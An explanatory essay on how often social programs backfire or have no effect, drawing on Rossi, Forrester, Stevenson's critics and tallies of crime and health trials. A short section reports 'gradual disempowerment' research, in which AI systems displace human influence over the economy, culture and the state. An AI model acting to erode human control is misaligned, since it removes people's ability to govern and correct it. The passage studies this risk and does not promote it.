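# How often social programs backfire and how often they have no effect

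## What counts as a null effect and what counts as backfire

A social program is an organised effort to improve people's behaviour or circumstances, such as job training, drug treatment, tutoring or delinquency prevention. For more than fifty years, researchers have tested some of these programs by comparing participants with similar people who did not take part. Some programs help. Many make no measurable difference, a result so common that the sociologist Peter Rossi named it the Iron Law of Evaluation in the 1980s. Others leave people worse off than they would have been without the program, which evaluators call backfire and criminologists call an iatrogenic effect, a term borrowed from medicine.

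The frequency of null effects and the frequency of backfire both matter because the two failures call for different responses. A program with no effect wastes money, staff time and the chance to try something else, and whoever runs it can reasonably try to improve it. When a program backfires, doing nothing would have been better even if the program were free, and running it more thoroughly may well do more harm. Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded system dynamics (the computer modelling of feedback in organisations and societies), thought people routinely confused the two. His *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971) describes a downward spiral in which a remedy worsens a problem through a process nobody can see, and the people in charge respond by applying more of the remedy. He warned more generally that intuitive policies in complex social systems tend to do nothing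 or make matters worse.

### A trial with 200 applicants

Null effects and backfire are both defined by net impact, which is the outcome with the program minus the outcome the same people would have had without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, and comparing people before and after a program doesn't reveal it. Suppose positive drug tests among participants rise from 15% to 22% in a year when they would have risen to 24% without the program. The program helped, though everyone involved will probably think it failed. Forrester complains at the start of his paper that the United States keeps attacking its social deficiencies while the symptoms get worse. Worsening symptoms alone are consistent with programs that help, do nothing or do harm.

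A randomized trial avoids the difficulty by letting chance decide who enters the program. *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (Stevenson, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which 200 people apply for a drug treatment program. A lottery admits 100 and turns away the other 100, and all 200 take a drug test a year after the program ends. Because only luck separates the two groups, they should be similar in motivation, family support and everything else, and larger groups should be more similar. The people turned away therefore show roughly what would have happened to the participants without the program.

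Say that 22 of 100 participants test positive, against 24 of 100 people turned away. The effect size is the gap between the groups, a fall of 2 percentage points. To compare trials that measure different things, researchers often divide the gap by the standard deviation of the outcome, which here gives about 0.05, a very small effect. Chance alone often produces a 2-point gap in groups of this size. The standard error measures how much the gap would vary if researchers reran the trial. Here it is the square root of (0.22 × 0.78)/100 + (0.24 × 0.76)/100, or about 6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 10. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they built this way would contain the true effect.

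The first two rows of the table use Stevenson's figures, and the others vary them.

| Positive tests, program group | Positive tests, control group | Difference (points) | 95% interval (points) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 of 100 | 24 of 100 | −2 | −14 to +10 | No effect detected |
| 18 of 100 | 29 of 100 | −11 | −23 to +1 | Just short of significance |
| 17 of 100 | 30 of 100 | −13 | −25 to −1 | Benefit |
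| 30 of 100 | 17 of 100 | +13 | +1 to +25 | Backfire |
| 2,390 of 10,000 | 2,400 of 10,000 | −0.1 | −1.3 to +1.1 | Effect near zero |

By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if a gap at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time when the program does nothing. Stevenson gives 18 against 29 as an example of a significant result, but the probability is about 7% on the ordinary two-sided test, which counts large gaps in either direction, so it narrowly misses. It would pass a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the program's favor. Such a test cannot detect backfire, however large the harm.

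Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists, and in a trial this small it is poor. If the program really cut positive tests from 24% to 18%, a reduction of a quarter that most agencies would be delighted with, a trial with 100 people in each group would find a significant result a little under one time in five. Reaching the customary 80% would take about 720 people in each group. The same weakness applies to harm. If the program raised positive tests from 24% to 30%, the small trial would miss it about five times in six. So a null finding from a small trial gives very little assurance that a program is harmless. (Low power also distorts what a whole collection of studies appears to show, which is a separate problem.)

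This is why "no effect detected" and "effect shown to be near zero" are different findings, although newspapers and sometimes researchers report both as "it didn't work". The result in the first row of the table is compatible with a program that cuts drug use by more than half and with one that raises it by two-fifths. The result in the last row rules out a change of more than about one point either way. Whether that counts as zero still depends on the setting. A one-point change is negligible to a clinic with 100 patients, but across a million people it means 10,000 more or fewer drug users, which a health ministry might refuse to call zero. Statistics alone can't determine what is "too small to matter", and the threshold is more credible if researchers set it before they see the results.

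### Backfire and its neighbours

A program backfires when it worsens the outcome it was meant to improve, compared with what would have happened without it. Evaluators usually estimate that comparison with a control group. This definition is stricter than everyday usage, which applies the word to almost any disappointing policy, and it follows the same idea as the economist Albert Hirschman's "perversity". *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman 1988) sorts the standard arguments against reform into perversity (the reform will produce the opposite of its aim), futility (it will change nothing underneath) and jeopardy (it will do too much harm to some other good, typically an earlier reform). Perversity requires that the reform move society in the wrong direction; falling short of a goal or having unexpected costs and side effects is not enough.

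Hirschman was cataloguing rhetoric, and he was suspicious of how easily people reach for the perversity argument. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) examines how critics now use his three objections against nudges and other reforms, and concludes that evidence sometimes supports the objections but that they are often speculation. A plausible story about how a program could do harm is therefore a reason to measure its effects, but it should not count as a case of backfire until someone has measured the harm.

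If the drug program cut drug use but its participants drank more, the extra drinking would be a side effect. It might still be bad enough to close the program, but that decision requires weighing one harm against another, which isn't necessary when a program backfires. Side effects are harder to distinguish from backfire in the case of low-cost housing, one of the policies Forrester examined with a computer model of a declining city. In the model, cheap housing attracts poor people until they far outnumber the available jobs, and the buildings occupy land that employers might have built on. Living standards then fall until people stop coming. A housing department that aims to house people could call the lost jobs a side effect. But Forrester lists the policy among programs for improving the depressed central city, and judged by that aim it backfires. Because the classification depends on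 whose statement of purpose one accepts, an evaluator needs to name the target outcome in advance and not change it later.

A program can harm a subgroup even when its average effect is null. Suppose that half of the 200 applicants are under 25. Among them, 15 of 50 participants test positive, against 6 of 50 controls; among the older applicants, the figures are 7 and 18. The totals are still 22 and 24, so the average effect is indistinguishable from zero, but the program appears to harm younger participants and help older ones. If that pattern is real, the sensible response is to stop admitting people under 25, which neither "it has no effect" nor "it backfires" would suggest. But anyone who looks long enough can find a pattern. If a program does nothing and researchers test ten separate subgroups, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40%. Stevenson quotes the economist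 Angus Deaton on funders who have paid heavily for a trial and press for at least one subgroup in which the treatment worked. Critics looking for harm can search subgroups in the same way. A subgroup result is much more credible when the researchers named the subgroup beforehand or when a second trial finds the same result.

Programs can also affect people who never took part, which evaluators call spillover. For example, a trainee may get a job that someone else would otherwise have had. Backfire in the strict sense means harm to the people a program was supposed to help, so it excludes harm to outsiders, although a government that answers to both groups has to add the effects together. Forrester argues that a city which makes itself more attractive draws in newcomers until crowding and unemployment cancel the improvement, and that its success can deepen distress in the country as a whole.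 The newcomers are outsiders when the program begins, but once they move in they belong to the city's poor, whom the program was meant to help. A study that followed only the original residents would leave them out, and one that compared the city's average income before and after would mix them in with everyone else.

### What Forrester claimed

Forrester's paper grew out of testimony he gave to a US House subcommittee in October 1970. He makes three separate claims under the heading "Characteristics of Social Systems", and these claims lead to different predictions. People usually remember the paper's message as a single idea, that social systems defy intuition.

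Jay Forrester's "Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems" argues that social systems are insensitive to most of the policy changes people choose. People look for causes near the symptoms of a problem, but a plausible cause found there is usually another product of the same feedback. Changing it achieves little because the rest of the system compensates. If this is right, most well-designed trials of social programs should find no effect.

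He next claims that every system seems to have a few points where influence does work, but that they are not where most people expect. Someone who finds one and relies on intuition, he says, will probably push it the wrong way. This is the claim that predicts backfire, and it applies only to those few points, so it is much narrower than the warning people tend to repeat.

Last, he holds that short-run and long-run effects usually conflict. A policy that improves matters within five to ten years tends to make them worse later, and policies that help in the long run may look bad at first. If he is right, a trial that stopped after two years could show a benefit that eventually turns into harm, or harm from a program that would help later.

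Hirschman observed that it is hard to argue that the same reform will be sharply counterproductive and will also have no effect, so different critics usually make the two arguments. Forrester can make both without contradiction because he mostly applies them to different policies. But he uses low-cost housing as an example of both. He first describes it as an insensitive point, where population rises to cancel the effort, and a page later as a sensitive point that planners push the wrong way. Both descriptions can hold if they refer to different outcomes (living standards return to the same barely tolerable level while the number of people trapped at that level grows), but he does not say so. A later list in the same paper replaces the wrong-way push with a trap involving side effects, in which suppressing one symptom causes trouble somewhere else. Forrester's later article *The Next Great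 Frontier* combines the two failures again, with feedback misleading people into "ineffective and even counter-productive action".

Forrester's evidence comes from models. He tested four urban programs on a simulated city: jobs for the unemployed, training for the least skilled, federal subsidy and low-cost housing. He described their effects as "between neutral and detrimental". By his own account, his models set out assumptions about how a system is built and are not statistical estimates from data. He thought the information people already had was generally good enough to build them. Such a model can show that a harmful feedback loop is possible and follows from stated assumptions, but not how often such loops dominate in real cities. Yet Forrester makes claims about frequency throughout, using words like "most" and "usually". His preliminary world model gives some reason for caution.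 In its basic run, quality of life had fallen far enough by 2020 to stop population growth, whereas the world's actual population passed eight billion in 2022 and was still rising.

### Gradual disempowerment

Forrester's worry has recently resurfaced in discussions of artificial intelligence. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" for the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. They contrasted this with scenarios in which AI systems seize control suddenly. They argue, for instance, that a state that no longer needs its citizens' labour has little incentive to keep them represented, and that AI could also give it unprecedented influence over how they think and act. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this type for assuming uninterrupted progress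 in AI.

The caution applies here because the feared process runs through several institutions that affect one another, and because nobody has a proven remedy. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, also says in its problem profile *Gradual disempowerment* that the best interventions are unclear. Forrester's claims suggest that if people know so little about the system they want to protect, their first ideas will probably do nothing and might hasten the loss.

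Some papers on AI policy argue that regulation will have no effect or will backfire. In the working paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that rules which sort AI systems into risk categories lead companies to design around the categories, so compliance rises while the harm moves to places regulators do not watch. This mostly predicts no net effect, with spillover, but Paz also thinks such rules can amplify the original harm, which would be backfire. The argument draws on systems theory and rests on general properties of complex systems. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, comes closer to predicting a pure null effect. It argues that attempts to use one system, such as politics, to correct another fail because the same short-sightedness has captured both. In *Lessons from complexity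 theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) start from similar premises about feedback and deep uncertainty but draw a milder conclusion. They propose principles for when to regulate, how to structure the rules and what level of risk should trigger them, rather than advising governments to hold back.

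## Rossi's iron law and why most programs change little

Forrester concluded from computer models that most policies achieve little. Peter Rossi, for decades a leading evaluator of American social programs, reached a similar conclusion by reading evaluations. Rossi (1987), in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, condensed twenty years of them into four "laws", each named after a metal that roughly indicated how robust he thought the law was:

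- Iron law: "the expected value of any net impact assessment" of a large social program is zero.
- Stainless steel law: the better the design of an assessment, the more likely it is to estimate a net impact of zero.
- Brass law: the more a program sets out to change individuals, the more likely its net impact is to be zero.
- Zinc law: only programs that are likely to fail undergo evaluation.

Rossi expected the stainless steel law to hold up better than the iron law. Weak studies often compare people who chose a program with people who didn't, and those who signed up may have been about to improve anyway. Administrators can create the same bias by admitting applicants who are already recovering. Random assignment removes this bias, which can also remove much of the apparent benefit. Stevenson cites a review of hot spots policing, which sends extra patrols to the places with the most crime.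 The average standardized effect was 0.17 in the non-randomized studies and 0.11 in the randomized trials.

The zinc law is the most encouraging of the four because it implies that good programs exist but go untested. For example, few people doubt that a pension raises a retired person's income. When researchers ran large experiments with guaranteed payments to poor families, they mainly wanted to know how much less the families would work, since the payments were income by definition. Rossi admits that nobody can verify the zinc law, because only an evaluation could show that an unevaluated program works. But if the law is even partly true, the share of evaluations with null findings overstates the share of programs that are useless overall.

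Rossi called his laws "slightly overdrawn" and listed exceptions. He wrote that old-age pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, had dramatically improved older people's lives. Medicaid had weakened the link between income and access to medical care, and federally subsidized family planning clinics had reduced births in the areas they served. Psychotherapy patients were on average a third of a standard deviation better off than controls. The evidence for these exceptions is uneven. A page after praising pensions, Rossi noted that nobody had ever rigorously evaluated them. He also mentioned "a few evaluations" that found effects in the wrong direction, but neither named nor counted them.

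Rossi later took much of it back. In *The "Iron Law of Evaluation" Reconsidered* (2003), he called the old paper a source of "considerable embarrassment" and attributed its fame largely to Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who as a senator used it to badger federal officials. Rossi had done no empirical research for the laws and had based them on a strong impression from reading a great many evaluations. By 2003 he had seen enough credible evidence of useful programs to say that the iron and stainless steel laws "cannot be taken seriously as originally stated". He still believed that most assessments found no effect or a marginal one, though he had no firm data on the numbers. He had also become more worried about the quality of the evaluations, most of which he thought were done by small agencies and firms, using weak designs and too few participants. Because the iron law rests on one expert's impression,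 it can't be used to estimate how often programs fail.

### What an expected value of zero means

An expected value is an average over many cases. The average effect could be zero because nearly every program does nothing, or because many programs help while a similar number do harm, so that gains and losses cancel. Backfire is common only in the second case.

Suppose evaluators run one trial of each of 100 programs. If no program has any effect, about five trials will show a significant result by chance, split roughly evenly between benefit and harm. If 50 programs help and 50 do equal harm, and each trial has 80% power, about 40 trials will show a benefit and about 40 will show harm. The average effect is zero in both cases, but in the second, a program picked at random is as likely to hurt people as to help them.

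Rossi's text supports reading the iron law as a claim that most programs do nothing. He says the law means that the best advance estimate for any program is "that the program will have no effect". Most of the assessments he describes found marginal effects at best, and his account of why programs fail is almost entirely about programs that don't work, with very little about programs that backfire.

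Rossi's evidence doesn't imply an average effect of zero, though. Many null results, a fairly long list of modest successes and a few programs that backfired would average somewhat above zero. His 2003 wording, that the "typical" assessment finds a program ineffective or only marginally effective, fits the evidence better. That is closer to a claim about the median than the mean, and it doesn't require harmful programs to offset the good ones.

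Rossi's iron law also does not show that harmful programs are rare. Rossi warned that evaluators who expect too much of a program design studies too small to detect its likely effects, including harms.

Gains and harms can also cancel inside a single program. In Baltimore, researchers gave released prisoners three months of minimal support payments, which lowered the re-arrest rate by 8 percent. The Department of Labor then asked state employment agencies in Texas and Georgia to test the payments in large randomized experiments. The agencies paid people only while they were unemployed, as they did with ordinary unemployment benefits. Recipients stayed out of work longer than the control group, and the reduction in re-arrests disappeared. Rossi thinks the longer unemployment led to more re-arrests, which cancelled any reduction from the payments. By the definitions used here, the program had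 a null effect on crime and a harmful side effect on employment. Unlike an inert program, it might lower re-arrests if the payments didn't depend on being unemployed.

### How a program ends in nothing

Rossi traces failure to three kinds of fault. The designers may misunderstand what causes the problem (problem theory), they may choose an activity that doesn't act on the cause (program theory), or an agency may fail to deliver the activity (implementation). A serious fault in any one of these is enough to make a program fail. If, hypothetically, programs had a 60% chance of avoiding each fault, and the three were independent, only about 22% would avoid all three. Most programs could therefore fail even when the people involved are fairly competent.

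His example of a faulty problem theory is the belief, behind many attempts to rehabilitate prisoners, that criminality is a personality disorder. He accepts that there was a lot of evidence for it. But changes in a country's crime rate don't reflect massive shifts in its people's personalities, and he doubts that a democratic government could bring them about.

The fault in program theory is clearest in a housing experiment that offered poor families a rent subsidy if they moved into homes that met certain standards. Few moved. Moving cost most of what the subsidy paid, and for some families it cost more. The families didn't care about the technical standards, and many were satisfied with homes that the experimenters classed as substandard.

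In Houston, police officers telephoned crime victims about a week after the crime to ask how they were and offer help. They reached about 230 people in a year. Most wanted their lost property back, which the police could do little about. Victims who received calls thought no better of the department than those who didn't. In Washington and Minneapolis, the authorities stopped treating public drunkenness as a crime and asked the police to take drunk people to detoxification centers. The trips didn't count towards an officer's arrest record, so officers didn't make them. Some early programs in the War on Poverty, the federal campaign of the 1960s, were never put into practice.

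Null findings of this kind are weak evidence about backfire, because a program that barely reaches anyone can't do much harm, even if a thorough version of it might.

A trial can also find little because the control group gets similar help elsewhere. Stevenson notes that in a large study of Head Start, the federal preschool program for poor children, about a third of the controls attended another preschool. Suppose any preschool raises test scores by 6 points, and every child offered a Head Start place attends. If a third of the controls go to other preschools, the controls gain 2 points on average and the trial reports an effect of 4. That fairly estimates what Head Start adds where other preschools exist, but it understates what preschool does for a child. The economists Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig describe a similar case in Vital City's *Incrementalism Beats YOLO*. A Mexican program that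 paid mothers whose children attended school and received preventive health care did well in a randomized trial, but New York City's version had more mixed results. Cook and Ludwig suggest that New Yorkers already had high rates of school attendance and preventive care.

Some effects fade. In a national trial of Job Corps, which trains disadvantaged young people, earnings rose for several years after the program, but the gain then disappeared. In an eight-site trial of employment programs for people who struggle to find work, only one site showed lasting effects on employment. Stevenson points out that subsidized jobs raise employment almost mechanically while the subsidy lasts, so researchers are more interested in what happens afterwards. Whether such a program "works" can depend on the date of the last survey. A few years of higher pay are worth having even if the gain doesn't last, and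 a study that measures only the final year will miss them. The gap can also close because the control group catches up, without participants' earnings falling.

Stevenson attributes these disappointments to stabilizing forces, which return people to the path they would have followed without the program. She compares a person to an orange in a large bowl, which rolls back when you stop pushing it up the side. She calls the opposite a cascade, in which a small push starts a series of gains. For example, a former prisoner gets a job, the job pays for housing, and stable housing makes it easier to stay off drugs. She thinks cascades are rare, partly because people have already made the best lives they can in their circumstances, so they have usually removed any obstacle that was easy to remove.

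Forrester attributed a similar insensitivity to feedback, but Stevenson acknowledges that her terms restate her evidence more abstractly without explaining it. Citing "stabilizing forces" therefore does not explain a null finding. An explanation would have to identify the force, such as a segregated job market that excludes trainees again once their training ends.

The image implies, though she doesn't say so, that lasting backfire would be rarer than a short trial suggests. An orange rolls back whichever way someone pushes it, so forces that erase a program's benefits should erase many of its harms too. This wouldn't hold for harms that change those forces, such as a criminal record that puts employers off for years.

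### Three successes that shrank

When a program succeeds in its first trial, the next trial often shows a smaller effect. Some of this shrinkage is predictable even if the program hasn't changed. In the drug treatment trial, a program that truly cut positive tests from 24% to 18% would show a statistically significant effect only if the measured difference happened to be at least about 11 points, nearly double the true 6. Funders then tend to retest the programs with the most impressive first results, which are the most likely to have benefited from luck.

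#### Arrest for domestic violence

The Minneapolis Domestic Violence Experiment, published in 1984, randomly assigned suspects in minor domestic assaults to be arrested, given advice, or ordered to leave. Arrest led to substantially fewer repeat incidents over the next six months. Suspects spent too little time in custody for their absence to explain the difference, so arrest itself seemed to deter them. Rossi listed the result among the exceptions to his iron law. According to *Causal Research*, a reply to Stevenson in Vital City, 176 jurisdictions had some form of arrest policy by 1987.

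By then the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, had funded six more trials in other cities. Only one found a statistically significant benefit. That count is weaker evidence against arrest than it seems, and pooling the data is more informative. If arrest had the same real benefit everywhere, but each trial had only a 30% chance of detecting it, six trials would produce no more than one significant result about 42% of the time. If each trial had an 80% chance, that would happen less than 0.2% of the time.

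Stevenson writes that researchers combined all seven experiments and found no consistent or large effect on repeat offending. Vital City's *The Precautionary Principle* replies that the pooled test covered five retests, in Charlotte, Colorado Springs, Dade County, Milwaukee and Omaha. The effect on repeat offending was not significant, but new victimization fell by 25% on average. If that figure is right, the benefit of arrest was smaller and less certain in the retests but did not disappear.

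The averages also hide harm to some of the people involved. Janell Schmidt and Lawrence Sherman used the seven experiments to work out whom mandatory arrest helped and whom it hurt. They recommended repealing mandatory arrest laws "to avoid unintended consequences" and giving police structured discretion. Conclusions about subgroups need caution, but Sherman had co-led the Minneapolis trial and had little reason to look for faults in the policy it inspired. Vital City's contributor adds that many jurisdictions adopted more flexible policies, although established arrest policies are hard to reverse because doing so can look soft on crime.

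#### Hawaii's HOPE probation

People on ordinary probation can often violate its rules several times before a judge revokes it and sends them to jail or prison for months. Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) punished every violation immediately but mildly, for example with 24 hours in jail for a failed drug test. A randomized trial found large and lasting reductions in drug use and in time behind bars. The result fit a popular idea in behavioral economics that people respond more to a small immediate penalty than to a large distant one. Within a few years, at least 160 places had adopted similar programs.

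The National Institute of Justice then funded trials at five sites, in Arkansas, Delaware, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Stevenson reports no detectable improvement over the probation those places already had. Some researchers credit the first success to the skill and enthusiasm of the judge who created the program, and a later trial on Oahu with the same judge gives some support to this explanation. Participants failed 21–30% fewer drug tests than controls and had 41% fewer arrests on new criminal charges, but their overall arrest rate and days in jail were about the same. Stevenson takes this unpublished study as evidence that the original success could not be repeated even in the same place, although its participants were defendants awaiting trial, not people on probation like those in the original program.

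The two sets of trials also had different comparison groups. According to an article in Vital City, a retest measures a program against whatever the new site was already doing, so the same program can have a smaller net impact where ordinary practice is better. It is unclear whether this happened with HOPE. Either way, a government that adopted HOPE because of the Hawaiian results should have expected a much smaller effect than Hawaii's.

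#### Multisystemic Therapy

Multisystemic Therapy tries to reduce offending by young people through therapy and practical support for them, their families and their peer groups. The first trial and three follow-up trials, all carried out by the treatment's originator, showed large reductions in reoffending. Stevenson summarises a later analysis of fifteen trials, which found a statistically significant but small benefit. The analysis also found signs that trials with null or negative results had gone unpublished. After adjustment for the missing studies, the estimate was close to zero and no longer statistically significant.

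Such adjustments are partly guesswork. They typically assume that small trials report larger benefits because those with disappointing results went unpublished, in which case the early effect was never real. But a small trial run by the treatment's inventor might also deliver better therapy, in which case the effect was real but hard to reproduce at scale. Under either explanation, an agency that runs the treatment with ordinary staff will probably see smaller benefits than the early trials reported.

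Averaged across the retests, the effects of all three programs moved closer to zero, and none was clearly harmful. This fits the interpretation of the iron law that most programs do very little. But all three had looked good the first time, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often programs do harm.

### The replies to Stevenson

In March 2024, Vital City and the Niskanen Center's magazine *Hypertext* published a special issue of responses to Stevenson, which Marginal Revolution's *Is there Hope for Evidence-Based Policy?* (2024) called excellent. Many of the responses accept her main finding, and the dispute is mainly about what follows from it. Aaron Chalfin, a crime economist, says in Vital City's *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?* that the claim is "difficult to argue with". Jennifer Doleac, another economist who contributed to the issue, firmly supports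 testing but also says, in Davis Vanguard's *Jennifer Doleac Says Criminal Justice Reform Must Follow Evidence, Not Assumptions* (2026), that "most of the good ideas we have aren't going to work".

Chalfin argues that a program doesn't have to transform lives, because a 5% or 10% improvement is worth having and small improvements can add up. This is a fair objection to Stevenson's pessimism, but it doesn't address her claim about how often trials find lasting effects, and it is a reason for optimism only if programs produce those small improvements.

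Vital City's *The Hubris of Social Scientists* argues that centuries of reformers have already found the large and easy improvements, so new programs will usually have modest effects that ordinary trials are too small to detect. In its example, earlier studies of health insurance, including randomized trials, generally found no effect on deaths, but two later studies of more than 4 million and nearly 9 million people found reductions. Wheeler's *Some things work* (2024) similarly argues that realistic successes in crime programs cut reoffending by something like 10%, and that trials need at least 1,000 participants to detect them. That may be too few, because a trial needs about 1,560 people in each group to detect a fall in reoffending from 50% to 45% with 80% power.

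Stevenson anticipates this objection in a footnote. She argues that if the programs worked, at least 40% of studies should find a significant benefit even with only 40% power, and only 24% did in the survey of 122 crime trials she relies on. However, 40% is high for small trials of programs with modest effects. The drug treatment trial had less than 20% power to detect a reduction of a quarter. So the small share of significant results doesn't show that the programs had little or no effect, though low power isn't evidence that they had benefits the trials missed.

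Anna Harvey argues in Vital City's *What Is ‘Gold Standard’ Evidence, Anyway?* that a tally of randomized trials leaves out most of the good evidence. Quasi-experiments use accidents of policy instead of random assignment, for instance by comparing people just above and just below a program's cutoff. Harvey lists many that found lasting benefits, such as less crime after children received health care and nutrition or grew up without lead exposure. She cites an analysis that found no more suspicious clustering around the significance threshold in two of the main quasi-experimental methods than in randomized trials, but Stevenson quotes research that found more selective reporting in one of the two. Harvey's list also consists of successes, which is a bigger problem. Asked what a full survey of quasi-experiments would show, she answers "I don't know!" and calls for someone to write one. Her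 examples disprove the claim that "nothing works," but without that survey we don't know the usual result.

Vital City's *The Case for Optimism* has the same weakness where it cites dozens of recent trials with positive results, collected in the newsletters of an organisation that promotes evidence-based policy. It also says, unfairly, that Stevenson relies almost entirely on one review from 2006, though much of her case concerns later trials, including the HOPE retests. More usefully, it suggests that agencies deliver programs badly and that research on training, caseloads and staff turnover could fix this. Rossi had said something similar, and it may be right, but an agency choosing a program today has to run it with its current staff.

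In Vital City's *It's Hard to Change People*, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that programs that try to change what people want usually fail, while those that change their circumstances or incentives do better. Hot spots policing, for example, makes crime riskier in a particular place. Summer jobs keep teenagers busy, which he thinks accounts for most of the reduction in crime. His explanation is close to Rossi's brass law, but it adds a reason. It would be stronger if he had sorted the programs before knowing which had worked. HOPE fits it poorly, because the program changed incentives about as directly as a program can and still failed at five sites.

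Some of the replies emphasize things that trials don't measure. Conversable Economist's *Pushback on Pessimism about Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) quotes John Maki, who ran a state agency in Illinois that funded anti-violence programs. He says participants remembered the relationships they had formed more than the results. In Vital City's *Data In, Garbage Out*, a journalist warns that trials track a few chosen outcomes and can miss unexpected effects. Neither observation rebuts a claim about measured outcomes. The journalist's warning also applies to harms that nobody thought to measure.

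Cook and Ludwig have the best evidence against the idea that stabilizing forces in society counteract every limited reform. Over the twentieth century, most American states raised the age at which pupils could leave school. The laws did not change the teachers, the schools or the pupils' families. Yet young people stayed in school longer, and each extra year raised their later earnings by 10–14% and improved their health. This lasting gain from a small change is close to what Stevenson means by a cascade. It is consistent with her claim, which is only that cascades are rare.

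Their second example, a Chicago program called Becoming a Man, had more mixed results. It teaches teenagers to notice and question their automatic reactions, and it cut arrests for violent crime by 45–50% in two trials. The effect faded after the program ended and was close to zero in later groups, although the uncertainty there was wide. The city then backed a more intensive program with mentors, and arrests for violent crime were still 39% lower after two years. Cook and Ludwig present this as trial and error working as it should, but this is a single case, and the newer program has not yet been through the kind of retesting that undercut HOPE's early results.

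Cook and Ludwig are more convincing about what to do next. Stevenson suggests that people who want change could provide help that has an immediate, direct benefit, continue with small programs in the hope of gains that are hard to measure, or seek systemic reform "with all its uncertainties". Cook and Ludwig reply that reforms on that scale can fail spectacularly, and cite the high-rise public housing that the US government spent billions building and later billions demolishing. Trials in which small programs do little are no reason to expect large ones to do good, and Stevenson doesn't claim that they are. But Cook and Ludwig chose their failures as selectively as Harvey chose her successes, so their examples don't show how often large reforms backfire.

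## How often trials find benefit, no effect or harm

Rossi relied on his impressions and Stevenson's critics mostly on examples, but other researchers have counted results. Their tallies cover crime programs, gang programs and the health effects of American social policies, so they are a poor guide to schooling or foreign aid. The share of significantly harmful results ranges from about 3% to about 20% across these tallies, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers chose and counted studies.

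Stevenson relies on a survey of 122 crime trials by Farrington and Welsh (2006), *Half Century of Randomized Experiments on Crime and Justice*. They looked for randomized trials from 1957 to 2004 that had at least 100 participants, measured offending and were reported in English.

In *When crime prevention harms*, Welsh and Rocque (2014) set out to count harmful results, starting from 15 systematic reviews by the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that reviews research on social policy. A systematic review searches for every study of a topic that meets stated rules, including unpublished ones. The reviews contained 574 studies in total. Many were not randomized, but all measured crime before and after the program among both participants and a control group.

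*Understanding Adverse Effects in Gang-Focused Interventions* (Rubenson, Galbraith and Huey, 2020) draws on a systematic review of 41 controlled evaluations of gang programs. For *Can Social Policies Improve Health?* (2020), Courtin, Kim and colleagues searched 5,880 papers, reports and other sources for randomized social experiments in the United States that had recorded participants' health. They found 38, which yielded 451 estimates.

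| Tally | Field | What the researchers counted | Significant benefit | Not significant | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrington and Welsh | Crime | 122 randomized trials | 29 (24%) | 93 (76%), including any harmful results | Not separated |
| Welsh and Rocque | Crime | 645 effect sizes from 574 studies | 232 (36%) | 391 (61%) | 22 (3.4%) |
| Rubenson, Galbraith and Huey | Gang programs | 41 controlled evaluations | Not separated | 33 (80%), including any beneficial results | 8 (20%) |
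| Courtin and colleagues | Health | About 104 estimates with adequate power, out of 451 | 49% | 44% | 7% |

Adding these rows together or averaging them would be misleading, because they count different things and some studies may appear in more than one row.

### Crime programs

Stevenson reports how many of the 122 trials succeeded and the direction of each result, but she doesn't separate significant harm from null findings. The estimate was in the desired direction in 77 trials, so at most 45 found significant harm. The number is probably far lower, since most of the 77 favorable results weren't significant and most of the others probably weren't either.

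The success rate hardly changed over half a century. Nine of the 37 trials up to 1981 (24%) found a significant benefit, as did 20 of the 85 later ones (24%). Farrington and Welsh nevertheless describe the later results as generally more encouraging. They may have been thinking of meta-analyses, which combine many studies into a single estimate and can detect effects that individual trials miss. Their article from a year earlier, *Randomized Experiments in Criminology* (2005), used meta-analyses to judge whole categories of program. These suggested that prevention programs, therapy for offenders, programs for violent partners, drug courts, restitution by juveniles and deterrent policing reduced offending. Boot camps and Scared Straight, which takes teenagers into prisons to frighten them out of crime, significantly increased it.

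Welsh and Rocque's tally is more informative because they sorted all 645 results by type of program. They counted a result as harmful if participants did significantly worse than controls on the study's main measure of crime at the latest follow-up.

| Type of program | Studies | Effect sizes | Beneficial | Null | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scared Straight | 7 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Second responder programs | 10 | 15 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
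| Boot camps | 32 | 43 | 4 | 34 | 5 |
| Court-mandated programs for domestic violence | 10 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Custodial versus noncustodial sentences | 23 | 27 | 11 | 14 | 2 |
| Drug treatment in prison | 55 | 55 | 27 | 24 | 4 |
| Drug courts | 154 | 154 | 71 | 78 | 5 |
| Anti-bullying programs in schools | 53 | 82 | 34 | 47 | 1 |
| Cognitive behavioral therapy for offenders | 57 | 57 | 17 | 40 | 0 |
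| Early family and parent training | 55 | 55 | 21 | 34 | 0 |
| Drug substitution | 45 | 48 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Self-control programs | 28 | 31 | 10 | 21 | 0 |
| Programs for serious juvenile offenders | 17 | 30 | 3 | 27 | 0 |
| Mentoring | 20 | 20 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Noncustodial employment programs | 8 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 574 | 645 | 232 | 391 | 22 |

Boot camps and drug courts each produced five harmful results, the most of any type, so Welsh and Rocque report them together. But drug courts, which supervise offenders' treatment instead of sentencing them in the ordinary way, have a much better record, with 71 beneficial results compared with four for boot camps.

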